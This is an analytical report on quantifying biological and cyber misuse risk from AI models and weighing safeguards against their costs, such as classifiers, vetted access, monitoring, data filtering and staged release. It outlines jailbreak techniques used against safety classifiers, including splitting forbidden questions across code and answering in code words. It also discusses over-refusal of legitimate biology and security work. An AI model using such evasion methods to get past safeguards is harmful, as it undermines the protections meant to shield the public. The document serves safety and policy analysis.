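### Expert forecasts of an epidemic

No laboratory trial can measure how many people will attempt an attack or how many would die, so researchers ask experts and forecasters to estimate both. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a survey of 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Both groups estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028.

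The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% assuming AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. Most participants did not expect this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025. By their own reasoning, many of them should therefore have given a higher initial estimate.

The median expert in the survey put the risk at 1.25% a year if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required firms that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. For an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, this reduction of 0.85 percentage points means 850 fewer expected deaths a year. A developer could not attribute the whole reduction to its own safeguards, because the experts judged them together with DNA screening.

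*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the risk from six parameters: the number of people with a given level of training, the share who could make a virus, the share the authorities would stop, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack would start an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it did. The model covers only individuals and very small groups. Unlike Clymer and colleagues, Righetti allows AI to affect how many people try, and doubles the rate of attempts among science graduates who are able to make a virus.

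Righetti considers a future AI that enables 10% more science graduates to make a virus like influenza and also helps with planning an attack. He estimates that, without further safeguards, expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The 90% range for the second figure is 1,200 to 305,000. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave their own estimates, which had a median of 8,000 deaths and a similarly wide range.

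A third set of forecasts shows how people respond to new evidence. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the result of Hong and colleagues' trial. The median prediction was that 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Virologists were furthest from the actual result, predicting 30% and 40%. The forecasters also gave a median chance of 0.3% for a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, but the middle half of their answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold spread. Among the 65 who answered again after learning the trial's result, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

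| Who made the estimate | Baseline chance a year | Chance with more capable AI | What the AI can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute | 0.3% | 1.5% | Match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test |
| Forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues | 0.3% | 0.7% | Make novices five times as likely to complete the core laboratory tasks |
| Righetti | 0.15% | 1.0% | Enable 10% more science graduates to make a virus, and help plan attacks |
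| Righetti's reviewers | 0.1% | 0.6% | The same |

These medians are closer than one might expect, but they describe different events. Parry and colleagues include laboratory accidents, for example, while Righetti counts only deliberate attacks by individuals or very small groups. The estimates are also not independent, because Righetti is an author of both the laboratory trial and the first survey's full report, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025).

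The experts expected AI to reach expert scores on virology tests years later than it did. They also expected AI to help novices in the laboratory much more than it did. The first error makes the risk look too low and the second makes it look too high, so no simple correction would fix their forecasts.

### Models of cyberattacks

Cybercrime is common enough to provide some data. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model estimates the expected annual loss in dollars by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success.

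Murray and colleagues estimate an attack's chance of success by dividing the attack into steps and multiplying the chance of completing each one, given success at the step before. Modest help at every step can therefore raise the overall chance of success a lot. For example, an attacker with a 60% chance at each of five steps succeeds about 8% of the time. If AI raises each chance to 70%, the attacker succeeds about 17% of the time.

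For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how each factor would change as AI solved harder problems on two standard hacking tests. They gave a range for each answer, discussed their disagreements and revised their figures. This process takes weeks or months, so for the other eight kinds of attack the researchers had a language model play five different experts and one human expert check its answers. A computer then drew values from the ranges many times to produce a spread of possible losses.

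In seven of the nine cases, the best AI of 2025 increased the expected loss, most of all for amateur phishing. It appeared to reduce the loss from state espionage and from ransomware attacks on large firms. Murray and colleagues think the apparent reduction is partly because the simulated experts gave ranges that were too narrow. Human and simulated experts both assessed one kind of attack, and the human estimates of the increase in risk were in places more than ten times the simulated ones. The researchers advise against using their exact figures to make decisions.

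The figures also describe inherent risk, because the models assume attackers have unrestricted use of the AI. To estimate residual risk, a developer would have to multiply the harm AI adds by the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards. In the ransom example, safeguards cut the added harm from $30 million to $10 million a year, which corresponds to a one-in-three chance of getting past them. The models also leave out any improvement in defences, which could make their estimates too high.

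A larger problem with using these estimates now is that AI has become better at hacking. The best system in the study solved 55% of the problems on one of the two tests, whereas OpenAI's Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. Current models are probably closer to the study's other scenario, in which AI reliably solves every problem in both tests and the expected losses are much higher still.

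### Why an estimate can be wrong by a factor of ten

Multiplying several uncertain numbers magnifies their errors. If each of four inputs is 1.8 times too low, the result is more than ten times too low. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel out, but some of the problems below affect several inputs at once.

#### Few incidents

The number of attempts is hard to estimate because people who plan attacks hide them, and few get far enough for anyone to notice. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that successful biological attacks are exceedingly rare because those who want to carry one out seldom have the skills. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that several people who work on biological risk still cite the cult Aum Shinrikyo, although the attack in which it killed 13 people in Tokyo in 1995 used a chemical weapon, not a biological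 one. The newspaper also describes University of Cambridge research, published in July, which found that Boko Haram militants had used several companies' AI models, including for help with designing explosives. This is evidence that violent groups will try AI, but it doesn't help much in estimating how many will attempt a biological attack. A risk model that covers only novices acting alone also excludes organised groups.

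Waiting for more data does not help much, because a decade without successful misuse is only weak evidence that a low risk estimate is right. In the worked example, the safeguarded model leads to successful misuse about once in 80 years, so a decade without any has a probability of about 89%. If every chance of success were ten times higher, that probability would still be about 30%.

#### Adaptive adversaries

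Attackers learn from failure, switch models and share what works, so a delay that testers measured before release may have shrunk six months later. Sharing also undermines the assumption that attempts are independent, because one discovery can help every attacker. If there were a 25% chance that the safeguards in the worked example would be useless for a whole year, uplift would be 10 deaths in a normal year and 26 in a bad one, or 14 on average. That average is below the threshold of 20 even though the bad year is well above it.

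Clymer and colleagues simulate a sudden failure of this kind. In their example, risk takes three months to cross the threshold because novices need time to use the newly available help. A developer that can repair its safeguards or restrict access within a month would therefore act in time. The delay would be much shorter for an attack that needed only a few answers from the model, and they leave that case unsolved.

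#### Weak testing

The accuracy of the estimated delay depends on who tests the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues want testers who are more skilled than the novices they stand in for, have at least the same resources, and earn more when they find a weakness. They warn against using testers who own shares in the company, since they would gain from an early release. The harmful requests also have to be representative of what a misuser would need, or the company may measure a long delay on requests that hardly matter.

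A moderate error in the test estimates is enough to change the decision. Suppose tests suggest that the safeguards hold the chances of success to 0.05% and 0.4%, but in real use the chances are 0.08% and 0.8%. Uplift is then 20.4 deaths a year, which puts the model over the threshold.

Tests of dangerous capabilities can overstate or understate the risk. Models' high scores on written biology tests led forecasters to overestimate how well novices would do in the laboratory with AI help. People may also take months to learn how to get the most from a new model, as the METR post points out, so an early trial can understate what the model will eventually help them do.

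#### Rare disasters

Average damage can depend almost entirely on events that have never happened. In the worked example, a success kills 1,000 people. If one success in 1,000 instead started an epidemic that killed 10 million, the average would rise to about 11,000 deaths per success, and uplift with the safeguarded model would rise from 10 to about 110. If the proportion were one in 10,000, the average would be only about 2,000. No available data could distinguish between these two proportions.

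Murray and colleagues asked experts for a best estimate and a range, but acknowledge that people find it hard to judge the likelihood of extreme losses intuitively. They suggest modelling those losses separately, and note that decision-makers might prefer to know the probability that harm will exceed a certain amount.

### Working with rough estimates

Some of these errors matter less when a developer compares two safeguards against the same threat. Suppose one safeguard would halve the chance of success for short attempts, from 0.05% to 0.025%, and another would halve it for long attempts, from 0.4% to 0.2%. In the worked example, the first prevents two deaths a year and the second prevents four. If there are actually a hundred attempts a year in the same mix, they prevent 20 and 40, so the second is still twice as good. But an error in the mix can reverse the ranking. With nine short attempts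 and one long one, the first safeguard prevents 2.25 deaths a year and the second prevents two.

The developer also has to decide how cautious its estimate should be. To show that a model is below a threshold, it makes sense to choose inputs that are more likely to overstate the risk than to understate it, as Clymer and colleagues recommend. However, if a developer doubles four inputs that are multiplied together, the result is 16 times its best estimate. Clymer and colleagues worry that evaluations this cautious would "cry wolf" and burden companies needlessly. The inflated figure would also make a further safeguard look up to 16 times as beneficial as it probably is, and could justify spending far more on it than the duty requires. For decisions about individual safeguards, a developer therefore needs its best estimate and a realistic range around it, even if it uses a more cautious figure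 to decide whether to release the model.

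## What further safeguards are available, and what do they cost?

A developer whose model's risk is already below the threshold can still improve its classifiers, check who its customers are, watch accounts more closely, pay outsiders to find weaknesses, filter the next model's training data, release models in stages, or pay for defences outside the company. Classifiers are the best measured of these safeguards and now need very little extra computing. Most of the remaining burden comes from blocked requests, lost privacy and delay, and it falls mainly on users, especially biologists and people who defend computer networks. A developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that anyone needs to run it, has fewer options and must use most of them before release.

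### Better classifiers for less computing

Anthropic trains its classifiers on artificial examples generated from a written set of rules, which it calls a constitution. The rules might allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making a chemical weapon. The first version used one classifier to check the user's request and another to check the model's answer. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this version cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that it required 23.7% more computing and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

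Testers later found two ways past it. They could scatter pieces of a forbidden question through computer code and have the model reassemble them, or have the model answer in code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemicals, so that the answer looked harmless on its own. These tricks make the model less useful to an attacker. One cut its accuracy on a test of advanced science from 74% to 32%, and another cut it to 49%.

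*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system was rebuilt in three steps. The researchers first used a single classifier that checks each answer together with the request that led to it. This more than halved the rate of serious jailbreaks but needed 50% more computing than the old pair of classifiers. They then added a smaller classifier that screens everything and passes only about a tenth of the traffic to the larger one. Finally, they replaced the smaller classifier with a probe, which adds almost no computing because it is a simple calculation on numbers that the main model already produces while it writes.

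| System | Computing cost (first version = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per million test queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer checked together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final system adds about 1% to the cost of running a large model. For a developer that spends $100 million a year running its models, that is about $1 million a year, compared with about $24 million for the first version. The safeguard was arguably too expensive in early 2025, but a year later its computing cost was no longer a strong reason to reject it.

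The evidence that the new system is also harder to break is weaker. Testers made 198,000 attempts and found one serious jailbreak, defined as one that gets answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. If the new system were as easy to break as the first version, they would have expected to find between three and four, with about a 12% chance of finding no more than one. They found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that gets answers that detailed to all eight questions. Expert testers outside the reward programme found some universal jailbreaks in the two-stage version without the probe, but they needed automated tools and a great deal of effort.

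False refusals have fallen by less than the 87% Anthropic reports. That figure compares the original 0.38% with the new 0.05%, but the 0.38% represents about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, an increase Anthropic did not find statistically significant. In Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%. Their system that uses the least compute also refuses slightly more often than the two-stage version it replaced. When they tested the probe separately, it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the ordinary classifiers did, so scientists may still face many refusals even if the average is low.

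### Blocking whole subjects

These low rates apply to classifiers that cover a narrow range of questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Users lose much more when a developer blocks a whole subject. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that covered offensive cyber work and most of biology and chemistry. When a classifier detects such a request, a weaker model answers instead. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but the rate probably varied widely with the user's work, from probably close to zero for a novelist to what may have been close to 100% for a working biologist.

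Many of these false refusals are deliberate. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block a margin of probably harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A developer can therefore nearly always reduce misuse a little further by widening the margin. This needs no new research and hardly any computing, but it blocks more legitimate work each time.

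Anthropic has since restored some of the access that its biology safeguards had blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff rewrote the rules with expert advice and retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% within two months of launch. Most of the benefit went to students, clinicians and people with everyday medical questions. Fable 5 still would not help with virology, toxicology or molecular design.

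For cyber work, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, will see about 60% fewer interventions per session than with Fable 5. Part of that reduction comes from a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software flaws but not write programs that exploit them. The rest comes from a more accurate classifier.

Refusals can also rise again. Three days after Fable 5's launch, the US government placed export controls on it after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around its cyber safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless programming requests. Blocking the technique probably had little benefit, because it had produced one program that exploited a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same program.

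Users can report false refusals only if they know about them. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic apologised for hiding some of Fable 5's safeguards from people who develop AI models, and agreed to make them visible. A developer that hides a safeguard gets fewer complaints and may underestimate the burden on its users.

### When blocked requests add to the risk

The developer pays for the computing and staff that safeguards require, though it can pass on some of that expense in its prices. Safeguards also burden the users whose requests are blocked, which the developer's accounts don't show. Most of this burden falls on biologists and network defenders because their questions look most like an attacker's. For example, a scientist making a live vaccine has to grow the pathogen that the vaccine is meant to protect against.

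Losing access to the strongest model can make a large difference to biology and chemistry researchers' work. Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, design proteins that bind to targets in the body, a first step towards many drugs. Nearly half of its designs worked, compared with the usual 10–15%. In August, Anthropic was still restricting these researchers to its less capable Opus models.

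In cybersecurity, blocking legitimate work can directly increase harm. A writer for AppSec Santa (2026) asked Claude Code about a new worm, a program that spreads itself, which targeted Claude Code. The writer wanted to know which files the worm was searching and where it sent the stolen data, but the classifier blocked the question.

In the ransom example, suppose a stricter classifier cuts the gangs' success rate from 3% to 2.5%, which reduces harm from $30 million to $25 million a year. The classifier also blocks consultants who look for weaknesses in small firms' networks. If the weaknesses they miss as a result raise the success rate by 0.3 percentage points, the classifier saves only $2 million a year. If they raise it by 0.6 points, annual harm increases to $31 million. A developer would not detect that increase if it measured only how many harmful requests it blocks.

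### Vetted access

Vetting customers lets a developer keep strict classifiers for the public and relax them for those with a good reason to ask. To get the relaxed version, a criminal needs a convincing false identity or a stolen account. Deterred criminals are hard to count, so the effect of vetting on misuse is largely unknown, but the burden on honest customers is much clearer.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers.

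| Tier | Work allowed | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests and writing exploits | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | 25 | None |

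Individuals can apply only for the lowest tier. They must show a passport or other official photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A small testing firm that wants Red Team Access must normally be at least a year old and have two certified testers. It must also supply evidence of past work, check its staff's backgrounds and control their devices. If it works for clients, it needs separate approval for each service.

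Large security teams can handle an approval process more easily than a freelance tester can. A decision that takes two weeks is little help to someone dealing with an attack today. Anthropic warns that its classifiers may block some permitted work even after approval.

OpenAI runs a similar scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. It began in February with automated identity checks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that the company later added tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves. Since September, individual members have also had to sign in with a hardware-backed passkey, which makes their accounts harder to steal, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

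Such checks sometimes reject honest people. A security researcher describes one case in a post on OpenAI's user forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*. OpenAI's scheme rejected the researcher after the identity check had succeeded, and its support staff could not escalate the case. Anthropic had approved the same person instantly. One complaint is weak evidence about the error rate, but a right of appeal would be an easy improvement.

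Biologists have had to wait longer for access than security workers. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, it was enrolling the first participants in its life sciences programme, and only a set of US organisations could use the model. *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the model's successor, which is also available only to vetted organisations. Until such programmes grow, most of the world's biologists must work under the classifiers' restrictions, without the access that would relieve them.

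### Monitoring, bans and rewards

A classifier checks one conversation at a time. Someone who splits a project into many innocent-looking requests may get past it, so developers also look for patterns across conversations and accounts, which requires them to keep the data. Since June, Anthropic has generally required 30-day data storage for all use of its most capable models, including by business customers. It promises not to train models on this data, to log each time staff view it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

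Even 30 days of data storage may be too long for a bank or a law firm. Anthropic therefore planned to introduce a system, in stages from the autumn, in which customers store the data on their own cloud infrastructure and, by default, carry out any human review themselves. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 without any storage, which protects their privacy but leaves Anthropic with less evidence of misuse.

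When monitoring detects someone misusing a model, the developer can close their account. A ban costs the developer little, but it delays a determined person only until they open another account. Anthropic says that companies trying to copy its models often use thousands of fake accounts. Bans therefore work much better alongside identity checks.

Thorough monitoring can take far more computing than a classifier. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that its monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors. This is only a rough guide to the computing needed to monitor customers for misuse, because the system watches for dangerous behaviour by models during internal training and testing. The system includes automated investigators that examine a model's actions in detail, and a developer might need something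 similar to spot an attack that a customer's AI agent carries out over several hours.

Developers also pay outsiders to report jailbreaks. Participants in one programme found a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's first classifiers. Those in another found none for Fable 5 in over 1,000 hours, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test, which suggests that the results depend heavily on who does the testing.

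Engineers have to confirm each report and fix the weakness, which probably costs more than the payments. Anthropic is setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels day and night. In the month before Fable 5's launch, it also doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cyber safeguards by moving people from other teams. Some of the work they left may also have reduced risk.

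### Filtering training data

The safeguards above try to stop people from using knowledge that a model already has. A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on language models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The researchers first searched the training documents for a list of suspicious terms. More than 90% of the documents contained at most one of these terms and were kept. In one version of the filter, a small classifier reviewed the rest. In a stricter version, the researchers discarded them all.

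Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The filtered models did much worse on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning (training a finished model further on new material). The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). People can usually undo other protections within a few hundred steps.

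A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information that someone supplies in the conversation or that it finds with a search tool. Adding a second protection helped against this, but none of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents.

Filtering may also work less well in larger models. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a model can combine separately harmless facts into a dangerous ability, and that removing all dual-use science would make the model much less useful for medicine and security. Legitimate biologists can give the model the relevant papers to recover some of the lost ability, but so can an attacker who has them.

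Filtering has similar limits in specialised biology models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes it as the usual safeguard for these models. The makers of Evo 2, for example, left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data. Other researchers later fine-tuned the model on excluded genomes and improved some of the abilities the filter was meant to limit.

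The 1% figure applies only if the developer filters the data before training. Filtering the data for a model it has already trained would mean repeating the whole training run. A continuing duty would therefore seldom require filtering for a model already in use, but could easily require it for the next one.

### Staged release and delay

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skills, only to selected organisations that protect important software (about 200, according to SC Media). The general public got a model of similar ability, Fable 5, in June. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains that the delay gave defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers had comparable tools. If defenders repair nothing in that time, the delay only postpones attacks by two months.

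Delaying a model's release until its safeguards are more precise makes every user wait, including people whose work carries no risk. Anthropic considered holding Fable 5 back until it had a more precise biology classifier, which it estimated would have taken weeks or months. It instead released the model with almost all biology blocked, which spared programmers and lawyers the delay but left biologists unable to use the model for most of their work.

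The lack of another safeguard can also cause delay. The export controls of June 2026 barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone from 12 June until 1 July. With better identity checks, it could have kept the model available to many of its American customers.

New security requirements for Astra led OpenAI to pause one kind of training for two weeks and caused what the company calls "great cost and delays" to its research. The developer and its investors bear the cost first, but later users also wait longer for the benefits.

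### Defences outside the company

A developer can also reduce the damage attackers do, whichever model they use. For example, Anthropic has set up a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software, the freely shared code on which many commercial products depend. Other measures the Frontier Model Forum lists are sharing information about threats, supporting research on defences and setting up early warning systems.

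Vaccine stockpiles would work similarly against biological attacks. In the worked example for novices, the safeguarded model is associated with 12 expected deaths a year, two of which would happen without AI. A stockpile that halved the deaths from each successful attack would prevent six, including one of those two. It would also protect people from attackers who used a rival's model. But a stockpile works only against diseases its vaccines cover.

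These measures don't block any requests or require customer data. Their main cost is money, and the benefits are spread so widely that each developer may prefer to let governments or competitors pay. It is also hard to say how much of a national stockpile one company should have to fund. Responsibility for software repair is easier to assign, since a developer whose model has found a flaw can at least report it and help fix it.

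### Open-weight release

Most of these options are no longer available once a developer publishes a model's weights. People who download them can remove any classifier and fine-tune the model to stop refusing, and a corrected version does not replace the copies they already have.

| Safeguard | Hosted model after release | Downloaded model after release |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | The developer can improve them at any time | Users can remove them |
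| Identity checks, monitoring and bans | The developer can add or tighten them | The developer has no accounts to check |
| Filtered training data | Only for the next model | Already built in, but users can add the material back |
| Restricting access | The developer can suspend the model | Too late |
| Outside defences | Available | Available |

A continuing duty for such a model would therefore apply almost entirely before release. The developer would need to consider filtering the training data before training began, and then test the model against people who fine-tune it and connect it to search tools. It would also have to count the harm for as long as people are likely to use the copies. Suppose a weakness discovered after release adds $5 million of harm a year. The harm is about $400,000 if the developer of a hosted model repairs it within a month, but $25 million if criminals use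 a downloaded model for five years. A test that would have found the weakness before release is worth far more for the downloadable model.

Open models also have benefits that a hosted service cannot fully match. O'Brien and colleagues mention greater transparency, independent research and less concentration of power. Researchers who could never afford to train a large model can study an open one in detail and look for ways to correct its faults. O'Brien and colleagues released their own filtered and unfiltered models so that others could examine what filtering does.

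Open weights also help some of the people who lose most from safeguards on hosted models. A hospital can analyse confidential records without sending them to another company. A freelance security tester doesn't have to wait for approval, and a toxicologist in a country without vetted access can still get help. If regulators banned open release solely because a released model can't be recalled, these users would lose a great deal, even where the model added very little to what criminals could already do.

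The case for openness is strongest for models with modest dangerous abilities, though developers should still take precautions that need few resources, such as filtering. It is weaker for a model that could give many people new help with a biological attack, because one serious mistake would be permanent. For models between these extremes, a developer could offer a hosted version first, learn how people misuse it, and publish the weights later. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that open models tended to trail closed ones by only six to twelve months, so even a short wait would use up much of an open model's useful life. But the wait would also be the developer's last chance to find a weakness while it could still fix every copy.

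## How would the cost of a safeguard be weighed against the risk it removes?

A developer with a continuing duty would have to adopt a safeguard unless it cost far more than the harm it prevented was worth. Where the harm is death, the developer could refuse only if

cost > disproportion factor × deaths prevented × value of preventing a death

The multiplication is easy, but people can disagree widely about every number in it, including what counts as a cost.

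Under HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, comparing a safeguard's cost with the risk it removes cannot justify exceeding the upper threshold or departing from relevant good practice. AI developers would probably need this comparison more often than most employers do, because regulators have endorsed few AI safeguards so far.

### The value of preventing a death

The value of preventing a fatality is an estimate of what a small change in the chance of a death is worth to society, as the Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should government choose between different life saving policy options* (2025) explains. It is not the price of a particular person's life. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay £20 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay £2 million to prevent one expected death, so the value is £2 million.

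HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* currently puts the cost of a fatal injury at £2,264,000, in 2025 prices. About three-quarters of that is for the loss of life itself, and the rest covers financial costs such as lost income and medical care. Other British figures are close. *greenbook* (Coverdale, 2026), the manual for a cost-benefit software package, gives the Department for Transport's value as £2.153 million in 2024. *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), from the UK Onshore Pipeline Operators' Association, adjusts HSE's 2001 figure for inflation to about £2.5 million, which it treats as a minimum.

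Officials can also count years of life instead of deaths. The Regulatory Policy Committee gives the Treasury's value for a year of life in full health as £70,000. Before discounting, preventing the death of someone with 40 healthy years left is therefore worth £2.8 million, while preventing the death of someone with five healthy years left is worth £350,000. A safeguard against a pathogen that mainly killed old people would be valued much less this way than if every death counted equally.

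Preventing deaths is only part of a safeguard's benefit. The UK Health and Safety Executive also counts avoided injuries, illness, environmental damage, and the cost of emergency services, evacuation and decontamination. For most cyberattacks, avoided financial losses would make up nearly all of the benefit.

### Choosing the factor

HSE says its nuclear inspectors' rule of thumb was to start from a disproportion factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. For risks to the public, they used 2 where the risk was low and 10 where it was high. Inspectors of other hazardous sites used similar figures. UKOPA recommends a factor of 10 unless a pipeline company has already set its own value. It rules out factors below 1, which would be biased against safety.

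HSE's example shows how the factor limits spending to prevent a rare disaster. An explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people and injure 340, but it has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year. Eliminating that risk for the plant's 25-year life is worth £9,283 at 2003 values. HSE considers a factor above 10 unlikely even here, so the operator might have to spend up to about £93,000, and would have to justify using a smaller factor.

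Many economists would set the factor at 1, which is the ordinary cost-benefit test. *ALARP—What does it really mean?* tries to reconcile that test with gross disproportion. The economists argue that when a safeguard costs ten times its benefit, the same money could prevent ten times as many deaths elsewhere. But a developer that saves £20 million by refusing a safeguard is unlikely to spend it on road safety or hospitals.

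There are also good reasons to favour safety when the people at risk do not share the developer's profits and the developer supplies the estimates. A factor above 1 makes it harder for a company to escape the duty by slightly understating a safeguard's benefit. But the factor is a crude correction, and a regulator that knows an estimate is biased should correct the estimate itself.

### A worked case

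In the earlier example about novices, a safeguarded model adds 10 expected deaths a year, and the threshold is 20. Suppose each death prevented is worth £2 million. Measure A would halve the risk for £25 million a year. Measure B would then halve the remaining risk for £60 million a year.

| | Deaths prevented a year | Value | Cost | Cost ÷ benefit | Required at a factor of 1? | At 3? | At 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
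| A | 5 | £10 million | £25 million | 2.5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| B, after A | 2.5 | £5 million | £60 million | 12 | No | No | No |

The developer is already below the threshold, but it would still have to adopt A at a factor of 3 or 10.

A factor of 2 would let the developer refuse A, and HSE's rules of thumb could be read as supporting that factor. If the 10 expected deaths are spread across 60 million people, each person's annual risk is 1 in 6 million, well below HSE's lower threshold. But HSE also expects duty holders to consider how severe a major accident could be, which is a strong reason to use a higher factor for a pathogen that might kill thousands at once.

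The decision about B is close, and it depends on the value placed on preventing a death. With a factor of 10, the developer must adopt B if that value is £2.5 million, as UKOPA suggests, because B then costs 9.6 times its benefit. At HSE's £2,264,000, B costs 10.6 times its benefit, so the developer doesn't have to adopt it.

The answer also depends on whether the developer considers A and B separately. Together they cost £85 million and prevent 7.5 deaths, a benefit worth £15 million. The cost is 5.7 times the benefit, so a regulator using a factor of 10 could require both. HSE's rule that an employer must adopt the combination that leaves the least risk might support this. But B would pass only because it was combined with A, which is cheaper. Adding B to A costs £60 million and prevents 2.5 more deaths, which is 12 times the benefit. It makes more sense to judge each measure by what it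 adds, as the table does.

An error in the risk estimate matters much more. If the true risk is ten times lower, A prevents half a death a year, worth £1 million. A then costs 25 times its benefit, so the developer can refuse it even at a factor of 10. If the true risk is ten times higher, the model causes 100 expected deaths a year, which breaches the threshold, and the developer can no longer cite cost as a reason not to act. Even A and B together would leave 25 expected deaths a year, so the developer would have to find further safeguards, restrict access or withdraw the model.

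### Lost profit and blocked research

HSE counts only costs that fall on the duty holder. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the government's guide to appraising its own proposals, counts every benefit, cost and risk that affects the wellbeing of UK residents. The two approaches can give different totals for the same safeguard. Suppose the £25 million for measure A is made up as follows.

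| Part of the cost | Amount | Developer's own cost | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and staff | £5 million | Counted | Counted |
| Profit lost to rivals | £8 million | Counted | Not counted, because rivals gain it |
| Research that users cannot do | £12 million | Not counted | Counted |
| Total | £25 million | £13 million | £17 million |
| Cost ÷ benefit | 2.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

At a factor of 2, the developer would have to adopt A under either approach. It could justify refusing only by adding its own lost profit to its users' losses, which mixes the two approaches. A regulator would need to choose one approach and apply it to every developer.

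For AI, it is better to count a safeguard's cost to society than only the developer's own costs. Otherwise, a safeguard that blocked most biology research would look cheap as long as few customers left. The cost to society also excludes profit that moves to a rival, so a company can't use competition as an excuse for skipping a safeguard. Profit that the developer loses and nobody else gains should still count, because society loses it too.

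HSE lets an operator count permanently lost production as a cost of a safeguard. If the operator only postpones production, as when an oil field stops for repairs, it can count little more than the interest on the delayed income and some extra running costs. AI developers would have a stronger claim to the full loss, because a model delayed by two months has two months less to earn money before rivals overtake it. HSE also asks whether the operator could avoid the loss by doing the work during a planned shutdown. The equivalent for AI might be to introduce a safeguard with the next model release.

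The research a safeguard blocks is hard to value. The developer could begin by estimating the value of the time researchers lose. If 2,000 biologists each lose 50 hours a year and an hour of their work is worth £60, the loss is £6 million a year. This estimate leaves out discoveries that are delayed or never made, which could be worth far more.

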